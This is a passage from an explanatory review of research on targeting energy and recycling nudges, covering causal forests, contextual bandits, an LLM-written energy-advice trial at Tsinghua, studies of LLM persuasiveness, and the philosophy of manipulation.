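A real city doesn't know which households are confused, and it has dozens of facts about each one that might matter. A causal forest is a machine-learning method that searches the results of a past trial for groups that responded differently. Knittel and Stolper (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Target Treatment*, used one on home energy reports. To build each tree in the forest, the software took these steps:

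1. It drew a random half of the households and a random subset of their characteristics.
2. It split those households at random into a training set and an estimation set.
3. In the training set, it looked for the cut-off that best separated households with large effects from households with small ones, such as "used more than 800 kilowatt-hours a month". It then split each side again in the same way, and stopped when the groups became too small.
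4. It sorted the estimation set into the resulting groups, called leaves.

The researchers grew 10,000 trees. To estimate the effect on a particular household, the software weights every other household by how often the two share a leaf. It then compares treated and untreated households using those weights, so the most similar households count most.

Using separate households in steps 3 and 4 is called honesty. The algorithm creates a leaf because the effect looked unusual in the training set, and some of that difference will have been luck. New households give a less biased estimate because the algorithm didn't use them to choose the leaf.

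### False gains

Choosing a rule creates the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose that 80% of households put out a clean cart whichever of two messages they get, so targeting is useless. A city tries each message on 400 households and picks the one that did better. By chance, the winner's apparent rate of clean carts will average 81.1%. If the city splits the households into two equal groups and picks a winner in each, the average will be 81.6%, and with 20 groups it will be 85.0%. The rule seems to improve as it becomes more detailed, but the rate in new households will still be 80%.

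The remedy is to fit the rule on some households and test it on others. The original trial assigned messages at random among the test households too, so researchers can pick out the households the rule would have chosen and compare those that got a message with those that didn't. This gives an unbiased estimate of the rule's effect without sending more messages.

In *Using Targeting to Optimize Program Design*, Gerarden and Yang (2022) looked for simple rules for choosing which households in a north-eastern US state to mail home energy reports, such as "mail households above a certain consumption and income". One rule, fitted to households that joined the programme in 2014, appeared to save $2.41 more per household per month than the actual programme when tested on those same households. When tested on households that joined in 2016, it saved 13 cents less than the actual programme.

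The later households were different, which may explain part of the drop. To exclude this explanation, the researchers split the whole sample of 49,536 households in half at random, fitted rules on one half and tested them on the other, and repeated this 100 times. They had calculated their headline result, that targeting could double the programme's energy savings, on the same households they used to find the rules. The doubling disappeared in the random splits, where the rules designed to save the most energy saved an average of 2.6 to 3.8 kilowatt-hours a month, compared with 3.6 for the actual programme. This test is a little harsh because the researchers fitted each rule on only half of the data, but it is a much better guide to what a utility could expect.

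Savings in money held up better. A rule based only on past consumption saved households about 40 cents a month after the cost of the letters, compared with 9 cents for the actual programme. That calculation used the retail price of electricity, which was nearly three times the estimated cost to society of generating it. Using the cost to society instead, the actual programme lost about 32 cents per household per month, and the targeted rule gained about 1 cent, which is hardly better than sending no letters.

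### Targeting home energy reports

Knittel and Stolper had far more data, from about 900,000 households in 15 groups of customers of the New England utility Eversource. The reports cut electricity use by an average of 9 kilowatt-hours a month, or 1%, and the forest's estimates of the cut for individual households ranged from about 1 to 33. In an earlier draft, Knittel and Stolper (2020) reported a range from a cut of 30 to an increase of 10, with signs of a boomerang effect among low users. They found almost no increases in the later version, so it is risky to read much into the extreme estimates.

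Sending a household reports for a year cost about $7, and the researchers valued electricity at 6.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household therefore had to save about 9 kilowatt-hours a month to cover the cost, unless it also valued the reports for their own sake, which the researchers allowed for. The average household was right at this threshold, so there was good reason to choose recipients carefully.

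The researchers fitted the forest on a random half of the households with complete data and tested it on the other half, about 124,000. The actual programme had mailed 102,853 of the test households, and the forest selected 66,256. The estimated net benefit rose from $0.58 per household per year under the actual programme to $2.79 under the forest's selection.

Nearly all of this gain came from sending fewer letters. A year of letters costs $7 per household, so leaving out about 36,600 households saves $2.07 per household in the test group, out of a total gain of $2.21. Targeting kept roughly the same benefits with a third fewer letters. That saving is worthwhile for letters, but text messages cost almost nothing, so the same kind of targeting would add little to a text campaign unless the texts annoyed people or backfired.

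The forest also did little better than a common-sense rule that used only past consumption. The rule came within about 10% of the forest's performance, and the difference could have been due to chance. This fits Allcott's earlier finding that the heaviest tenth of users cut their consumption by 6.3%, while the effect on the lightest tenth was indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers fitted rules to households that started in 2014 and tested them on later ones, the forest produced about three times the actual programme's net benefit, and the simple rule again came close. The rule from the most complicated ordinary regression selected no households for mailing.

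Energy reports therefore work best on the heaviest users, whereas the student reminders worked badly on those least likely to file. One likely reason is that heavy users have more electricity to save, while a student can only file or not. Without a trial, it would have been hard to predict the pattern in either case.

A pattern found for one intervention may not hold for another, even when both target the same kind of behaviour. The households that responded most to Eversource's reports were older and slightly less educated than those that responded least. *Causal Tree Estimation of Heterogeneous Household Response to Time-Of-Use Electricity Pricing Schemes* (2018) applied a causal forest to electricity prices that vary by time of day. The households that responded most to those prices appear to have been younger and better educated.

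Evidence more closely related to waste comes from online fashion, where retailers often destroy returned clothes. *Smart Green Nudging* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 117,304 customers of a European retailer. Telling shoppers that returns harm the environment reduced returns by 2.6% without hurting sales. The researchers estimate that using a causal model to choose who sees the message would roughly double the effect.

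Doubling a 2.6% reduction would be useful, but it may depend on having the right data. *The Smart Green Nudge* (von Zahn, Bauer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version with about 50,000 customers, found that the message increased returns among some customers, whom targeting could leave out. Choosing recipients with a model trained on ordinary shopping data worked little better than showing everyone the message. The gain appeared only when the researchers added public statistics to each customer's data. The retailer chose to keep the untargeted message permanently.

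All of these gains are estimates of what a rule would have achieved in a past trial. A utility could test a rule directly by randomly assigning some districts to it and others to the usual mailing list.

### Learning while sending

A causal forest needs a finished trial, during which many people get the worse message. A contextual bandit instead learns while it sends messages. It is named after the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine, because the problem resembles choosing between machines with unknown payouts. In each round, the software observes the context, such as the household's last cart, chooses a message and observes a reward. It observes the reward only for the message it sent, so it has to balance using the message that looks best against trying the others.

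Thompson sampling is a common way to do this. Suppose the software can send one of two messages, instructions or a reminder, to households that put out a plastic bag last week. For each message, it starts the round with a prior, a curve showing how probable each possible success rate is. Two numbers set the curve's shape and work like counts of clean and contaminated carts. The instructions have 12 and 8, which gives an average success rate of 60%. The reminder is newer and has 2 and 2, which gives an average of 50% with much more uncertainty.

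The software draws one random success rate from each curve, say 57% for instructions and 66% for the reminder. It chooses the message with the higher draw, so this household gets the reminder. The household's next cart is clean, so the software updates the reminder's counts to 3 and 2, which raises its average to 60%. It then repeats the process for the next household.

With the original counts, the reminder would win the draw about 36% of the time, which is also the probability, given those counts, that it is the better message. If the reminder keeps failing, its curve will narrow around a low value and the software will rarely send it. The software therefore experiments less as the evidence becomes clearer.

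To personalise messages, the software could keep separate counts for each group, or use a regression that shares information between similar people. *Set Membership Estimation for Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) gives the example of a phone app that chooses between several walking suggestions and sending nothing, based on things like the weather, the time and the user's recent activity. The reward depends on the user's steps over the next 30 minutes. The model has one term for how much the person would walk anyway and another for the effect of a suggestion. The first term is the same whatever the app does, so it doesn't affect the choice. A bandit therefore needs to predict only the user's response to a suggestion accurately, not their overall behaviour.

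A model can easily fail to personalise messages even when it uses data about each person. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) uses Thompson sampling to choose among four types of message, based on traits such as confidence in one's own ability. In the algorithm as printed, those traits add the same amount to every message's score, so they can't affect which message is chosen. To personalise, the model would need terms that combine a trait with a message, such as one that captures whether reminders work better on confident people.

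A bandit algorithm would learn slowly about recycling because a weekly collection gives at most 52 responses a year from each household, while a phone app can get several a day from each user. The software would have to pool data across households, as *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) describes for health trials. A bandit that quickly drops a message also leaves little evidence about how much worse that message was. Designers can require the algorithm to collect enough data for a statistical test afterwards, but more people will then get a message that is probably worse.

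### Guessing people's traits

Some proposals go further and match messages to a person's psychological weaknesses. In *Nudging Using Autonomous Agents*, Nallur, Renaud and Gudkov (2024) argue that a smartphone could infer someone's cognitive biases (predictable patterns in judgement) from how often they check social media, how quickly they answer messages and which sites they visit. A learning algorithm could then find "with a high degree of accuracy" which nudge would work on that person. They cite no trial for this claim and acknowledge that there is no fixed method for identifying which of the more than one hundred catalogued biases a person has.

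Such a system has to infer a household's trait from data and then predict its response from that trait, and both steps are uncertain. In the town with 600 confused and 400 forgetful households, sending everyone instructions would produce 36 extra clean carts. A perfect classifier would raise that number to 56. A classifier that was right about 70% of the households in each group would raise it to 41, and one that was right about 60% would leave it at 36. A classifier can therefore be clearly better than guessing and still be useless for choosing messages.

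In Knittel and Stolper's data, a household's past electricity consumption was a far better guide to how it would respond to a message about saving energy than its commercial "green awareness" score. On a scale of 1 to 4, that score averaged 2.21 among the fifth of households that responded most and 2.17 among the fifth that responded least, a difference that could be due to chance.

Attitudes can still matter. Knittel and Stolper cite a study by Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn in which politically liberal households cut their energy use by two to four times as much as conservative ones after getting the reports. But a system can make use of a trait without identifying it. If a household has ignored three reminders and responded to one set of instructions, that record is more direct evidence of which message will work than a personality profile. Using the record also avoids collecting sensitive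 data, and probably avoids some of the moral problems of exploiting a known weakness.

### Where targeting goes wrong

The most basic mistake is to reward the algorithm for the wrong outcome, such as clicks, which are tempting because they arrive within minutes. Suppose that 30% of residents open a message with an alarming headline and 5% of those sort their waste better afterwards, while 15% open a plain one and 20% of those sort better. The alarming message gets twice as many clicks, but it leads 1.5% of residents to sort better, compared with 3% for the plain one. A bandit rewarded for clicks will learn to send the worse message, and will send it more often as data accumulate.

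Relying on survey answers causes a similar problem. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025) used a causal forest to estimate how messages changed each person's intention to save water and energy. This method can identify whose stated intentions changed, but a rule based on its estimates might favour people who readily agree with a survey over people who would turn down the heating.

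Another problem is that a message's effect can fade or grow over time. The standard contextual bandit assumes that today's message has no influence on tomorrow's context (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024), which is false if people tire of reminders or form a habit. In Lima, continuing the text reminders made no clear difference by the last three weeks, but a system trained on the early weeks would have kept sending them.

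Energy reports have the opposite pattern. The average saving at Eversource rose from 6.4 kilowatt-hours a month in the first year to 11.5 in the second and 14.4 in the third. At the researchers' prices, that electricity was worth about $5, $9 and $11 a year. A utility that judged the $7 letters on their first year alone might have dropped many households just before they became worth mailing. Software can account for this by including past messages in the context and measuring results over months, but it will then learn more slowly.

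Small groups limit what any of these methods can learn. If detecting a tailored postcard's small advantage over a plain one takes about 12,600 households, detecting it separately in each of four groups would take about 50,000, which is more households than many cities have. Athey and colleagues had data on tens of thousands of students, yet the real differences in how people responded were only about 55% to 79% as large as their forest predicted. For a city the size of East Lansing, the data can probably support only a rule with one or two cut-offs.

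An accurate rule can concentrate the benefits on people whose behaviour is easy to change. One of Gerarden and Yang's rules would have mailed reports only to households with incomes above $70,000. Removing income from the rule still left richer households favoured, because they use more electricity and the rule had a cut-off based on consumption. Adding each household's lowest monthly consumption to the rule brought recipients' incomes much closer to those of the whole sample. At Eversource, by contrast, the most responsive households had somewhat lower incomes and cheaper homes. A utility should therefore check who a rule leaves out, and perhaps offer those households something else, as Knittel and Stolper suggest.

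In recycling, focusing on persuadable households could also miss most of the contamination. Suppose a postcard has a 20% chance of stopping a household that puts 0.2 kg of plastic bags in its cart, and a 2% chance of stopping one that puts in 5 kg of rubbish. A rule that maximises the number of clean carts would choose the first household, although the expected reduction in contamination is larger at the second (0.1 kg, compared with 0.04 kg).

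## Messages written by language models

The algorithms in the previous section choose among a few messages that people wrote in advance. A large language model (LLM), an AI system that generates text, can write a new message for each household every week. In a field trial in Beijing, students who got LLM-written advice used about a fifth less electricity than students who got only a report of their usage. But the trial was small, and it can't show whether the advice worked because it was tailored to each student or whether any advice would have worked.

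### How the Tsinghua system writes a message

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, describe a chatbot for students in the dormitories of Tsinghua University. It appeared as an ordinary contact on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, and sent each student a weekly message about electricity and hot water for showers. Software prepared the message in four stages:

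1. It summarised the student's recent use and compared it with that of participants of the same gender and level of education.
2. It updated a profile of the student, based on a survey, the latest readings, the advice from earlier weeks and any comments the student had sent.
3. It searched a library of advice, which the researchers had compiled from 3,219 public documents, for suggestions that suited the profile. An LLM added ideas of its own, and the system kept those that seemed most feasible, relevant and likely to save energy or water.
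4. It set each suggestion in an everyday scene and expressed the estimated saving in familiar terms.

A message about hot water, for example, might suggest a slightly shorter shower, describe how that would fit into the student's normal routine and compare the monthly saving to something the student could picture. These descriptions resemble the "when X happens, I will do Y" plans used in earlier recycling experiments. The student's new readings and comments then went into the profile for the following week.

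Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a library before writing, keeps the suggestions close to published advice. In this system, GLM-4-Plus, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, searched the library, and OpenAI's o1 family of models wrote the text. A researcher checked every suggestion for safety before it was sent and found none that raised concerns, but this check would not necessarily have caught an exaggerated estimate of the savings.

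The system relied on the LLM to select advice that looked suitable and, unlike a bandit algorithm, never estimated the effect of a message. The LLM could do this from the first week, when a bandit would still have almost no data, but advice that looks suitable may have no effect.

### What the trial found

The trial ran from November 2024 to January 2025 with 233 students. The researchers recorded four weeks of normal use, then randomly assigned the students to three groups and sent each group five weekly messages. One group got a link to a text report of its usage, another got the same report as a picture in the chat, and the third got the picture with the LLM's advice. No two participants shared a room, and nobody knew that other versions existed.

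| Weekly message | Electricity per room per day | Saving from baseline | Hot water per person per day | Saving from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text report | 2.58 kWh | 14.1% | 34.7 litres | 4.3% |
| Picture report | 2.53 kWh | 16.0% | 32.1 litres | 11.5% |
| Picture report and LLM advice | 2.03 kWh | 32.4% | 31.1 litres | 14.1% |

The advice group used 0.56 kilowatt-hours less electricity a day than the text group (p = 0.014) and 0.49 less than the picture group (p = 0.023). Each p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the messages made no difference.

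The hot-water result was weaker. The advice group used 3.6 litres a day less than the text group, but the p-value was 0.087, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Most of that gap also appeared in the group that got only the picture. The LLM's advice accounted for 1 litre of it, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.627). Li and colleagues suggest that saving electricity is easier because turning off an unused light doesn't reduce comfort, whereas taking a shorter shower does.

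The evidence for the advice is the 18.3-point gap between the advice group and the text group, not the 32.4% saving. Every group received messages and used less electricity than before, so it is unclear how much of that fall would have happened over the winter without them.

That gap is still very large for a green nudge. Home energy reports save nearly as much electricity a day, but the American homes studied used about twelve times as much as these rooms, so the saving was only 1 to 2%. Li and colleagues cite an earlier Chinese experiment in which extra information raised savings by about 6 and 14 percentage points over plain feedback, but also several trials in which adding information had little or no effect.

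Shared meters make the size of the effect harder to believe. Each meter serves two to four Tsinghua students, according to the team's earlier survey, *Potential of large language model-powered nudges*, but only one student per room took part. If four roommates each used a quarter of the 2.58 kilowatt-hours, the one who got the advice would have had to cut their own use by almost 90% to save 0.56. With two roommates, it would be 43%. Participants may have saved on shared things such as lighting, their roommates may have joined in, and the estimate may also be too high.

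A trial this small is likely to overestimate the effect somewhat. Based on the p-value, the true gap could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 1.0 kilowatt-hours a day, or 4% to 34% of baseline use. The standardised effect across both electricity and hot water was 0.25, which is typical of the small trials in Nisa and colleagues' review and far above the average in the large ones.

### What could explain the savings

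The electricity analysis covers only 169 of the 233 students, and the hot-water analysis 166, because the researchers excluded anyone with more than 40% of their daily entries missing or invalid. Losing over a quarter of the sample can undo the benefit of random assignment. For example, students who found the advice annoying might have stopped reporting, leaving the keener ones in the advice group. However, the researchers cleaned the data without knowing who was in which group, the losses were similar across groups, and the electricity result held up in a test of how much selective dropout could matter. Dropout is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

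The students also supplied the data. Each day they looked up their meter readings and shower bills on a university website and typed them into the chatbot. The typed figures had matched screenshots in a pilot study, so the researchers did not ask for screenshots in the main trial. A weekly consistency check flagged fewer than 1% of the electricity figures. These checks would catch careless typing, but not necessarily a student who adjusted the figures slightly to please an encouraging chatbot. A repeat of the trial could take the records directly from the university, which already holds them.

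The setting was also unusual because all three groups reported daily, so everyone who got the advice was checking a meter every day. The reporting can't explain the difference between the groups, but the same advice might do much less for a household that never looks at its meter.

Even with perfect data, the trial could not have shown that tailoring helps, because only the LLM group got advice about what to do. A printed list of ten ways to save electricity might have worked just as well. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested several elements together and can't say which of them mattered. A better comparison would give some students their own usage report with advice that the LLM had written for someone else. That advice would have the same style and length but wouldn't be tailored to them.

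The advice group's cumulative lead over the text group was 8.4 points after the first round and 18.3 after the second. It then stayed between 17.9 and 19.3 points, although weekly updates kept adding to the students' profiles. This suggests that better knowledge of each student was not the main cause, since the lead should then have kept growing too. Updating may still have helped by keeping students interested. Those who answered the surveys rated the last messages as slightly more accurate and easier to act on than the middle ones, and students in the advice group were more likely to open a report and reply (70%, compared with 57% and 58% in the other groups).

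### What the messages cost

Over five rounds, the models processed about 182,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per student, which cost about $8. Each student saved only about $2 worth of electricity and hot water at the university's prices. The $8 doesn't include the time of the researcher who checked the suggestions, which would become a serious expense for a city sending every household a weekly message.

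The energy balance was much better. Running the models took an estimated 0.05 to 0.3 kilowatt-hours and about a litre of water per student, compared with savings of about 20 kilowatt-hours and 126 litres. Even if the trial greatly overstated the effect, a saving of just 0.1 kilowatt-hours a day would come to 3.5 kilowatt-hours over the five weeks, more than ten times the highest estimate for the computing. The computing estimates exclude training the models.

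Each weekly message from the system at Tsinghua took 10 to 60 watt-hours, partly because the system processed about 36,000 tokens to produce it. That is roughly as much energy as 24 to 140 short queries to OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 0.42 watt-hours for such a query and 0.30 for a Google search.

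The financial cost should be a temporary problem. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the same rate applied to energy advice, the $8 would have fallen below $2 in a little over six months and to about 5 cents after two years.

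### Good intentions and simulated people

Before the field trial, the Tsinghua team surveyed students about their intentions to save water and energy. In *Potential of large language model-powered nudges*, students rated these intentions after seeing an example usage report, an example report with LLM advice, or neither. Among the 1,416 students with valid answers, the average rating out of 5 was 3.63 for those who saw neither, 3.79 for those who saw the ordinary report and 3.93 for those who saw the report with LLM advice. The paper describes the LLM version as 88.6% more effective because it raised intentions by 0.30 points, compared with 0.16 for the ordinary report. The examples didn't contain the students' own data, so the survey measured how much students liked the idea of tailored advice, not how they responded to receiving it.

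The field trial gives some support to the earlier doubt about choosing recipients by their survey answers. In the survey, intentions rose most among students who spent less money and had weaker beliefs about conservation, but in the field trial, estimated savings were largest among students with bigger budgets and stronger environmental attitudes. The field estimates come from a small sample, so this reversal may be partly noise.

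Chatbots that hold a single conversation about the environment have done less well. Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, recruited about 1,200 American adults and analysed data from 1,129. Some read a fixed statement about climate change and plastic. Others had a five-round conversation with a chatbot that either used the same approach with everyone or first asked about their lives and then tailored its arguments. In each condition, the messages used one of four strategies, such as moral appeals or asking people to imagine their future selves.

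The real participants changed little, and neither chatbot did noticeably better than the fixed statement at influencing their behaviour or intentions. The future-self strategy did raise intentions slightly in the personalised chat (p = 0.04), and the ordinary chatbot slightly improved attitudes to sustainable consumption (p = 0.034). With so many outcomes and strategies, chance alone would probably produce a few results like these.

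Doudkin and colleagues ran the same experiment on two sets of LLM-simulated people. One set copied the traits of the real participants, and the other was entirely invented. Scores for attitudes to sustainable consumption, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.02 among the real people, 0.14 among their simulated copies and 0.25 among the invented people. *From Synthetic to Human* (2025), the published version of the study, calls this a "synthetic persuasion paradox".

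Testing messages on simulated people would be much cheaper than a field trial, and exaggerated effects would do little harm if the simulations ranked the messages correctly. The researchers had used 15,000 simulated conversations to choose their four strategies from a list of seven, dropping social norms among others. But across those four strategies, the changes in simulated people's reported behaviour had an almost perfect negative correlation with the changes in real people's. This leaves little reason to trust simulations to pick the best messages, although four data points, with real changes close to zero, don't prove that they pick the worst.

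Remshard and colleagues cite this study as evidence that personalisation can backfire, because the personalised chatbot lowered intentions compared with the fixed statement. However, the analysis behind that result pooled real participants with AI-generated ones, who made up about two-thirds of the sample. Among the real participants alone, the personalised chatbot had no significant effect on intentions. The chatbot was also at a disadvantage because it spent the first two of its five rounds asking about things like age and hobbies, which left only three for the environment.

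A later experiment from the same laboratory again found that a text chatbot had no effect. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, asked 576 Americans to choose between products with more and less packaging, before and after a conversation with an AI. Out of four choices, people who typed to a chatbot picked almost exactly as many low-packaging products as people who had no conversation. Talking avatars, including a beluga whale and a likeness of Greta Thunberg, raised the number by 0.4 to 0.6. But nobody bought anything, and none of the avatars increased the share of a bonus that people pledged to a climate cause. Perhaps a voice and a face hold attention better than text, which would be discouraging for systems that send written messages.

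### Climate advice and climate doubts

People might get more from a chatbot if they already want to act but lack the facts. Remshard and colleagues tested this with 1,201 Americans who were highly concerned about climate change. One group talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that had information on the emissions saved by different actions and on each person's circumstances. It could avoid recommending a heat pump to a renter, for example. Other participants talked to ordinary GPT-4.1, searched the web or did neither.

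Afterwards, everyone ranked 14 actions by how much they reduce emissions. The control group's rankings were wrong by an average of 4.26 places per action. Random guessing would give about 4.64, so even these concerned people knew little about which actions reduce emissions most. The specialised chatbot reduced the error to 4.01, a significant improvement on the control group and on ordinary GPT-4.1 (4.23), but not on a web search (4.18).

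The results for intentions were less clear. On a five-point scale, intentions to take high-impact actions averaged 3.56 among people who had used the specialised chatbot, compared with 3.40 in the control group, 3.36 after a web search and 3.43 after talking to ordinary GPT-4.1. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the web search was significant, though the difference from the control group was just short of significance (p = 0.051). Better knowledge didn't explain the stronger intentions.

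The design also has the same weakness as the Tsinghua trial. The specialised chatbot had both climate data and personal details, so the experiment can't show which of them improved the rankings. The climate data seem more likely to have done so, since a person's circumstances have little to do with the average emissions from a flight.

Conversations with climate sceptics show larger changes, at least at first. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked people for their main reservation about climate change, such as a belief that its causes are natural. An LLM then answered it with facts and evidence. People became much less sure of their reservations, whereas a standard message about the scientific consensus had no such effect. The conversations also increased donations to a climate charity more than the standard message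 did, which is better evidence than a stated intention.

About 35 to 40% of the effect remained after a month. Remshard and colleagues report that in a similar study by Hornsey and colleagues, the effect disappeared within two weeks. Li and colleagues cite a trial outside climate research in which chatbots made parents more willing to vaccinate their children against HPV, but the gain had disappeared by day 45 and vaccination did not increase. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to keep someone sorting their waste for a year. Repeated contact might make the effect last, as it did with home energy reports, but the five weeks at Tsinghua were too short to tell.

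### Whether LLMs persuade better than people

The evidence on how persuasive language models are has changed quickly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and people (a standardised effect of 0.02). But its search ended in May 2025, and the studies used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the comparisons involved a single written message rather than a conversation.

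Newer evidence suggests that language models can be more persuasive than people. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), by Liu, Salvi and colleagues, compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, with people paid to steer quiz-takers towards particular answers. The quiz-takers followed the model 67.5% of the time and the human persuaders 59.9% of the time.

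Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with elite debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 typed conversations. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a policy, the AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

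The AI also raised more money than canvassers when participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about Save the Children. Compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers had to type, without using their faces or voices, so this doesn't show that a chatbot would raise more than they would on a doorstep. It is still strong evidence that an LLM can change what people do with real money.

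The AI's advantage seems to come from sheer volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were accurate. A postcard or a weekly phone message has room for about as many words as one of the debaters' replies, so an LLM's short nudges may be little or no more persuasive than a competent human writer's, though it could write thousands of them.

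Persuasion by both AI and people also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants in the policy experiments again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude became less persuasive even within the session, apparently because it argued for the wrong answer about half the time and people learned to trust it less. An energy adviser might avoid that decline if its advice were accurate, but might not if it exaggerated savings, since residents can check their bills.

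More persuasive arguments also may not be more effective nudges. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI raised the rate at which people signed real petitions by more than 10 percentage points. But across models and types of conversation, the effect on people's attitudes did not predict the effect on their actions.

### Whether personalisation adds anything

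Only one of the seven studies that Hölbling and colleagues pooled tested personalised messages. In that study, Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 personal information about the people it was debating. Its success rate was 64.4%, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which means its odds of success were 81.2% higher than those of human debaters without such information. This figure is often cited as evidence of the power of personalised AI, but it compares GPT-4 with personal data to humans without it. Measuring the benefit of the data alone requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it.

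*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier paper by Hackenburg and colleagues, tested personalisation in several ways. The researchers put people's initial opinions and reasons into the prompt, trained models on personalised conversations, and trained another model to select the most persuasive reply for each person. Personalisation helped a little, but much less than using a larger model or training it to persuade. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the wider literature as divided. Some studies find that messages matched to personality or values beat generic ones, while other large studies find little benefit over a good generic prompt.

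Personalisation can also do harm when it is wrong. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals that matched the recipient raised more than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals written for a different kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. This raises the accuracy a targeting system needs. In the earlier example of confused and forgetful households, a classifier that was right about 60% of the time only broke even. If households dislike mismatched messages, the same classifier would do harm.

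Nearly all of this evidence concerns tailoring to personal characteristics such as politics or personality. Tailoring energy and recycling advice to what people do and what they have at home seems more promising, because it can change which advice is correct. Telling a tenant to install a heat pump is useless in any tone, and a household that already rinses its jars doesn't need a reminder. But the main tests of such tailoring by an LLM, the Tsinghua trial and the climate chatbot, didn't compare tailored advice with an untailored version of the same information.

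The models in these studies were also less capable than the strongest public models of December 2026, which were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The o1 models used at Tsinghua were about two years old by then, and even Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had successors. The newer models are probably more persuasive in long conversations, since larger models have tended to be. They may make less difference to a short weekly message, because suggesting that someone turn off a light is a simple task. They could be more useful for analysing a year of meter readings to find which appliance is wasting electricity.

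Cheaper models would also make it easier to run the missing comparison between tailored and untailored advice. If tailoring accounts for half of the 0.56 kilowatt-hours a day, a trial would need about 290 students with usable data in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting its effect, based on how much the readings varied at Tsinghua. The original trial had fewer than 60.

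## When persuasion becomes manipulation

A city that chooses its recycling messages only by their results may use guilt or made-up statistics, if those work best. Many people would call such messages manipulative. Philosophers disagree about what makes them so, and their disagreement extends to messages that cities really send, such as comparisons with the neighbours.

Manipulation is usually contrasted with coercion, which works through force or threats, and with rational persuasion, which works by giving good reasons. But plenty of harmless influence, such as a cheerful tone of voice, is also neither coercion nor rational persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics that people ordinarily call manipulation, including charm, exaggeration, nagging and guilt trips. It is hard to define manipulation in a way that covers all ten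 but excludes harmless influence.

A manipulative message may still be the right one to send. Sunstein (2025), in *Defining Manipulation*, treats manipulation as presumptively wrong, much like lying, so a strong enough reason can justify it. For example, a doctor might manipulate a patient into avoiding a serious health risk. Showing that a recycling postcard manipulates people therefore doesn't settle whether cleaner recycling is a strong enough reason to send it.

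### Control over one's own choices

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch distinguish freedom from autonomy in an essay that Collins (2018) quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*. Freedom depends on which options a person can choose, while autonomy is the control people have over their own evaluations and deliberation. A nudge leaves freedom almost untouched, but it reduces autonomy if it works by something other than rational persuasion, because the resulting action partly reflects the nudger's tactics.

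Hausman and Welch imagine that subliminal messages work and that a government flashes "Brush your teeth!" on television. A driver who wears a seat belt to avoid a fine has worse options than before but still weighs them herself, whereas a viewer who brushes his teeth because of the flash doesn't weigh his options at all. Hausman and Welch think the flash could be a greater threat to liberty, in a broad sense, than the fine, although it carries no penalty. If they are right, a nudge can be objectionable even when people remain free to do otherwise. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, gives a cruder example, in which someone slips Valium into a rich uncle's dinner before asking him for a loan. The uncle can still refuse, so this would count as a nudge under Thaler and Sunstein's definition.

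But hardly any real influence bypasses deliberation completely. If manipulation had to work like a subliminal message, none of the encyclopedia's ten tactics would count, because the target of a guilt trip still thinks about what to do. But if any non-rational influence were enough, a persuader's smile would be manipulative. Hausman and Welch concede that purely rational persuasion may be impossible, and say that persuasion and manipulation differ in aim. A persuader tries to convince people with facts and valid arguments, whereas a manipulator exploits something like inattention to get people to make a choice they don't judge to be best. This is sensible, but it depends on the sender's intentions, which becomes a problem when the sender is software.

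A city has to send its reminders at some hour, but that does not entitle it to pick the hour when the recipient is most upset. Defenders of nudges often reply that some influence is unavoidable, since a cafeteria, for example, has to put some dish at eye level. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a passenger on a packed underground train who can't help bumping into people and uses this as cover to bump a rival for a job out of the door.

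People may also have no settled judgement for a nudge to override. In his later paper, Hausman emphasises that people often form preferences on the spot, and that a default can influence which ones they form. He therefore judges paternalistic nudges by rules of thumb about what is usually good for people, such as saving for retirement. Those rules are less useful for judging a postcard about plastic bags, because it mainly benefits someone other than the recipient.

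### Faulty beliefs and feelings

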